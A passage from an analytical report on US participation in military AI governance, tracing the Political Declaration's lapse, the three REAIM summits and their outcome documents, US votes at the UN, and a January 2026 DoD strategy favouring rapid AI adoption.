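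Austria's role lends some support to the officials. It has sponsored UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and called for negotiations on a treaty, yet it also led one of the Declaration's working groups. At least one leading supporter of a treaty seems to have thought it could support both. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave out most of the military software the Declaration covers.

Still, the appeal to state practice works only if states change their practice and others can see the change. Private meetings make this difficult to check, and somebody has to keep organizing the meetings.

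### The Declaration since 2024

The full group was supposed to meet again in 2025, but there is no public sign that it did. The last known event was a discussion on the margins of the UN in October 2024, recorded in UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a survey of 2025, mentions the Declaration only as one of the existing initiatives in a UN report. The group could have met privately, though the State Department had publicized its first meeting.

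Horowitz, who had presented the revised directive for DoD in 2023, wrote about the Declaration again in February 2026, this time from outside government. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, he and Kahn described the Declaration's help for other militaries as work "previously done" and suggested that the REAIM summits take over some of it. Coming from Horowitz, that wording is fairly strong evidence that the program has stopped.

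American diplomacy had also changed. In December 2025, the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI that passed 167 to 5. A year earlier, only Russia and North Korea had opposed a similar resolution. In September 2026, American and Russian negotiators removed provisions on ethics and oversight from a draft UN agreement on AI weapons, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing The Washington Post.

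IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reported in November that the United States still says it prefers voluntary guidelines to binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Declaration is a set of voluntary guidelines that dozens of governments have already accepted, but Washington seems to have let its implementation lapse.

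## The United States at the REAIM summits

Horowitz and Kahn's suggestion would move some of the Declaration's work into a forum that Washington does not run. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits to widen a discussion that had long centered on autonomous weapons, according to RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traced the first summit back to the Dutch parliament, where a motion in 2021 had urged ministers to pursue a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons. The summits have instead produced three documents that are not legally binding.

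The United States led the work on the Declaration and sought commitments only from governments. At REAIM summits, it is one of many governments invited, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), companies showed their products in a "Responsible Innovation Hub" in The Hague. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described a similar exhibition by Korean firms in a Seoul hotel lobby.

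Much of the AI that armed forces adopt comes from civilian companies, so it makes sense to include them in the summits. But the summit documents address many recommendations to "all stakeholders", which makes it hard to hold any particular government or company to them.

### The Hague, February 2023

The first summit brought about 2,000 delegates to The Hague on February 15 and 16, 2023. Its outcome document, the Call to Action (REAIM, 2023), has 25 points. In most of them, the signatories acknowledge or encourage something. A few come closer to commitments. The signatories agreed to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions, and they stressed the importance of safeguards and human oversight. They also invited states to develop national strategies and principles for military AI. This required very little of the United States, because DoD had adopted its own principles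 three years earlier.

The official list of those that joined the 2023 summit document has 57 names, including China and the United States (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). Reuters reported a higher total in *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, counting more than 60 countries, including China. In a later Reuters article, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) wrote that China had stayed out of both earlier documents, which the official list contradicts.

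Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* noted that Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not join. The organizers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. TechSpot reported that Israel attended but did not sign.

China supported the Call to Action, as it has never done with the Declaration, but the Call committed its signatories to little. Human rights experts complained to Reuters that the text failed to address AI-guided drones or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. The text does mention escalation as a concern, but it contains no specific measure to prevent it.

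The United States endorsed the Call to Action and launched the Declaration at the same summit. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, invited all states to join the United States in "implementing international norms" on military AI, while China recommended working through the UN. DoD's known contribution was helping to draft the Declaration.

### Seoul, September 2024

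Ninety-six countries sent government representatives to the second summit, in Seoul, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024). South Korea's foreign ministry reported that 61 states supported the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that the United States supported the document but China did not.

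The Blueprint gave more practical guidance than the Call to Action. It covered the whole range of military activity, from command and intelligence to training and logistics (REAIM, 2024). The signatories agreed to maintain "appropriate human involvement" in developing, deploying and using military AI, including through measures on human judgment and control, according to AL24 News' *REAIM summit declaration calls for maintaining ‘Human Control’ over military AI*. The United States accepted this language in Seoul, although its negotiators had dropped a phrase on human judgment from its own Declaration ten months earlier.

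RSIS warned that the Blueprint would achieve little unless countries committed resources to carrying it out. The Declaration soon faced a similar problem.

The clearest evidence of DoD participation in a REAIM summit also comes from Seoul. A photograph in Dawn shows Radha Plumb, then the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, on a panel about responsible use. The main public accounts of the three summits name no other DoD official. Her appearance is consistent with the task the Pathway gave CDAO of promoting DoD's principles abroad, but as DoD's most senior AI official she had good reason to attend anyway. The photograph also does not show that she helped negotiate the Blueprint.

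### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain hosted the third summit on February 4 and 5, 2026. It drew more than 1,500 registered participants and over 80 delegations, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI*, 2026). The hosts wanted to put the principles of the first two summits into practice and called the outcome document Pathways to Action. The document has 28 numbered paragraphs, the last 21 of which are recommendations (REAIM, 2026), although Reuters counted 20 principles.

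At the summit, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. The United States and China declined. More governments joined afterward, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45, still about a quarter fewer than had supported the Blueprint.

Most of DoD's usual partners went ahead without it. Of the 15 other members of the AI Partnership for Defense, all but Israel and Estonia are on the Spanish list. Pakistan, which was not among the Declaration's early endorsers, is also on the list.

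American companies could still take part. At the summit, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI. UNIDIR (2026) named Microsoft and Hitachi America among its collaborators on the guidelines. This is a practical advantage of an open format, but a company's participation cannot commit the government that buys its products.

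### How the A Coruña text compares with the Declaration

Much of what the United States declined in A Coruña was close to what it had been asking other governments to accept since 2023.

| Subject | The Declaration | Pathways to Action | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Take steps such as legal reviews (B) | Conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare (16) | Very close |
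| Oversight | Senior officials oversee high-consequence AI (C) | Set clear chains of command (20); name a national focal point (21) | Similar aim, different method |
| Bias | Take proactive steps to minimize it (D) | Recognize it as a challenge that better assurance can address (11) | The Declaration asks for more |
| Documentation | Keep methods, data and documentation auditable (F) | Keep audit trails and documentation, with incident reporting (18) | Close; A Coruña adds incident reports |
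| Training | Users and approving officials understand a system's limits (G) | Operators and commanders understand its limits, after a familiarization phase (13) | Very close |
| Uses and testing | Define uses explicitly (H); test throughout a system's life (I) | Tie systems to the use cases for which they were tested (15) | Very close |
| Failures | Have safeguards, such as the ability to disengage a system (J) | Consider risk assessments before deployment and update them (14) | The Declaration asks for more |

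Measures A and E, on adopting principles and exercising appropriate care, are so general that they have only loose counterparts.

Paragraph 21 of the A Coruña text encourages states to appoint a focal point, for example "a Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent". DoD's CDAO had already appointed such an official by 2022.

The texts also differ in ways that could matter to the United States. Under paragraph 12 of the summit text, AI that helps people make decisions should "support, not replace" human judgment, a subject the Declaration's ten measures omit. Paragraph 8 mentions human rights law alongside international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. Under the summit text, states should also consider ways to build confidence in one another, including visits to facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The summit's help for developing countries would include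 technology cooperation.

These additions are heavily qualified. The confidence-building measures are voluntary, visits should take place only "where feasible and consistent with national security", and paragraph 12 lets the degree of human involvement depend on the circumstances, much as DoD's directive on autonomous weapons does. A government that already accepted the Declaration would have had to change little to comply.

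The preamble may have been harder to accept, because in it the signatories took note of recent UN work on military AI, including a General Assembly resolution that the United States had opposed two months earlier. Taking note is the weakest way for diplomats to acknowledge a resolution, but an administration that objected to the UN's role might still have disliked the reference.

### Explanations for the refusal

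The US government appears to have given no public reason for declining. The closest it has come is its explanation of its votes at the UN. The United States supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the next one in December 2025, when only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted with it, according to the United Nations. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States also voted against a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which a General Assembly committee approved by 115 votes to 8.

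In its *Explanation of vote* on the first of these, the United States promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the resolution would lead toward centralized control over the technology and American troops. The resolution encouraged states to keep discussing the subject and established three days of informal talks. The United States stayed away from those talks, held in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare 2026).

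The American delegation also called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI and pointed out that DoD was the first military to adopt ethical principles for AI and a policy on autonomy in weapons. American diplomats had used those documents in 2023 to persuade other countries to accept shared commitments, but now cited them as evidence that the United States did not need a UN process.

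This reasoning does not easily apply to the A Coruña summit. In the same statement, the United States welcomed discussion of military AI outside the UN, which is what REAIM provides. Refusing the summit's text may even work against the American preference, because if governments lose interest in REAIM, more of the discussion will probably move to the UN. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told the summit that REAIM was at an inflection point, and UNIDIR linked REAIM's future to the growth of UN processes on the same subject.

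People at the summit gave Reuters several explanations, though mostly for the reluctance of governments in general:

- **Transatlantic tension.** Attendees and delegates said that strained relations between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about their future, had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. The Spanish list offers some support for this. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all joined the Call to Action in 2023 and rely heavily on the United States for their defense, and none of them is on the 2026 list. But Ukraine is, and it also had strong reasons to avoid annoying Washington.
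- **More concrete commitments.** Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a document that was not binding. This is a weak explanation for the United States, since the Declaration was about as concrete, unless Washington had also cooled on its own commitments.
- **Competition.** The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restraining themselves while their adversaries do not. China's refusal would make that fear stronger. Yet China also refused the Blueprint in 2024, and the United States endorsed it anyway.

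None of these explains very well why the United States changed its position between Seoul and A Coruña. The most plausible general explanation is the change of government in January 2025, since the UN statement shows that the new administration was much more suspicious of international rules for AI. But this does not identify who made the decision about A Coruña or which part of the text they disliked.

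### The January 2026 AI strategy

DoD had adopted a new AI strategy less than four weeks before the summit. In a January 9 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the goal of making the department an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins".

Hegseth set a deadline of 30 days after public release for getting the latest commercial models to DoD's users. He also gave a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate wherever they slow down experiments and fielding.

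The memo does not call Responsible AI one of the blockers, although Defense One (2026) reported that it was. It deals with Responsible AI in a separate passage and gives the term a new meaning. DoD must not use models whose developers have built in ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". These requirements address a real problem, because a supplier's terms of use could stop the military from doing something the law permits. But they shift the main question from how DoD should restrain its own use of AI to how much its suppliers may restrain it.

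Hegseth was blunter in a speech that month. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said, according to Air University, and he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. "Equitable" is the DoD principle behind the Declaration's measure on bias. The memo does not mention or repeal the five principles, but it orders CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy, an instruction broad enough to cover the Pathway.

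The strategy and the A Coruña text both require military AI to stay within the law, but they conflict on timing. The summit's recommendations include risk assessments, robust testing and a period of familiarization before troops use a system in operations. A military could do all of this within 30 days for a simple office tool, but would find it much harder for software that helps choose targets.

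In the Call to Action, the United States had agreed that adopting AI too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage, and that adopting it too early, without enough testing, could cause inadvertent harm. Hegseth's memo prioritizes speed on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not reliably do what its users intend.

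Hegseth mentions allies in only one sentence, where he proposes to "leverage" their access, capabilities, investments and insights. He does not direct DoD to promote norms or principles abroad, a task it had under the Pathway.

The strategy and the refusal are consistent with each other, but no public evidence shows that one caused the other. Both may reflect the administration's wider views on AI. The Council's lapse is a less likely cause of the refusal, because the Council had ended about six months before the summit and never had authority over such decisions.
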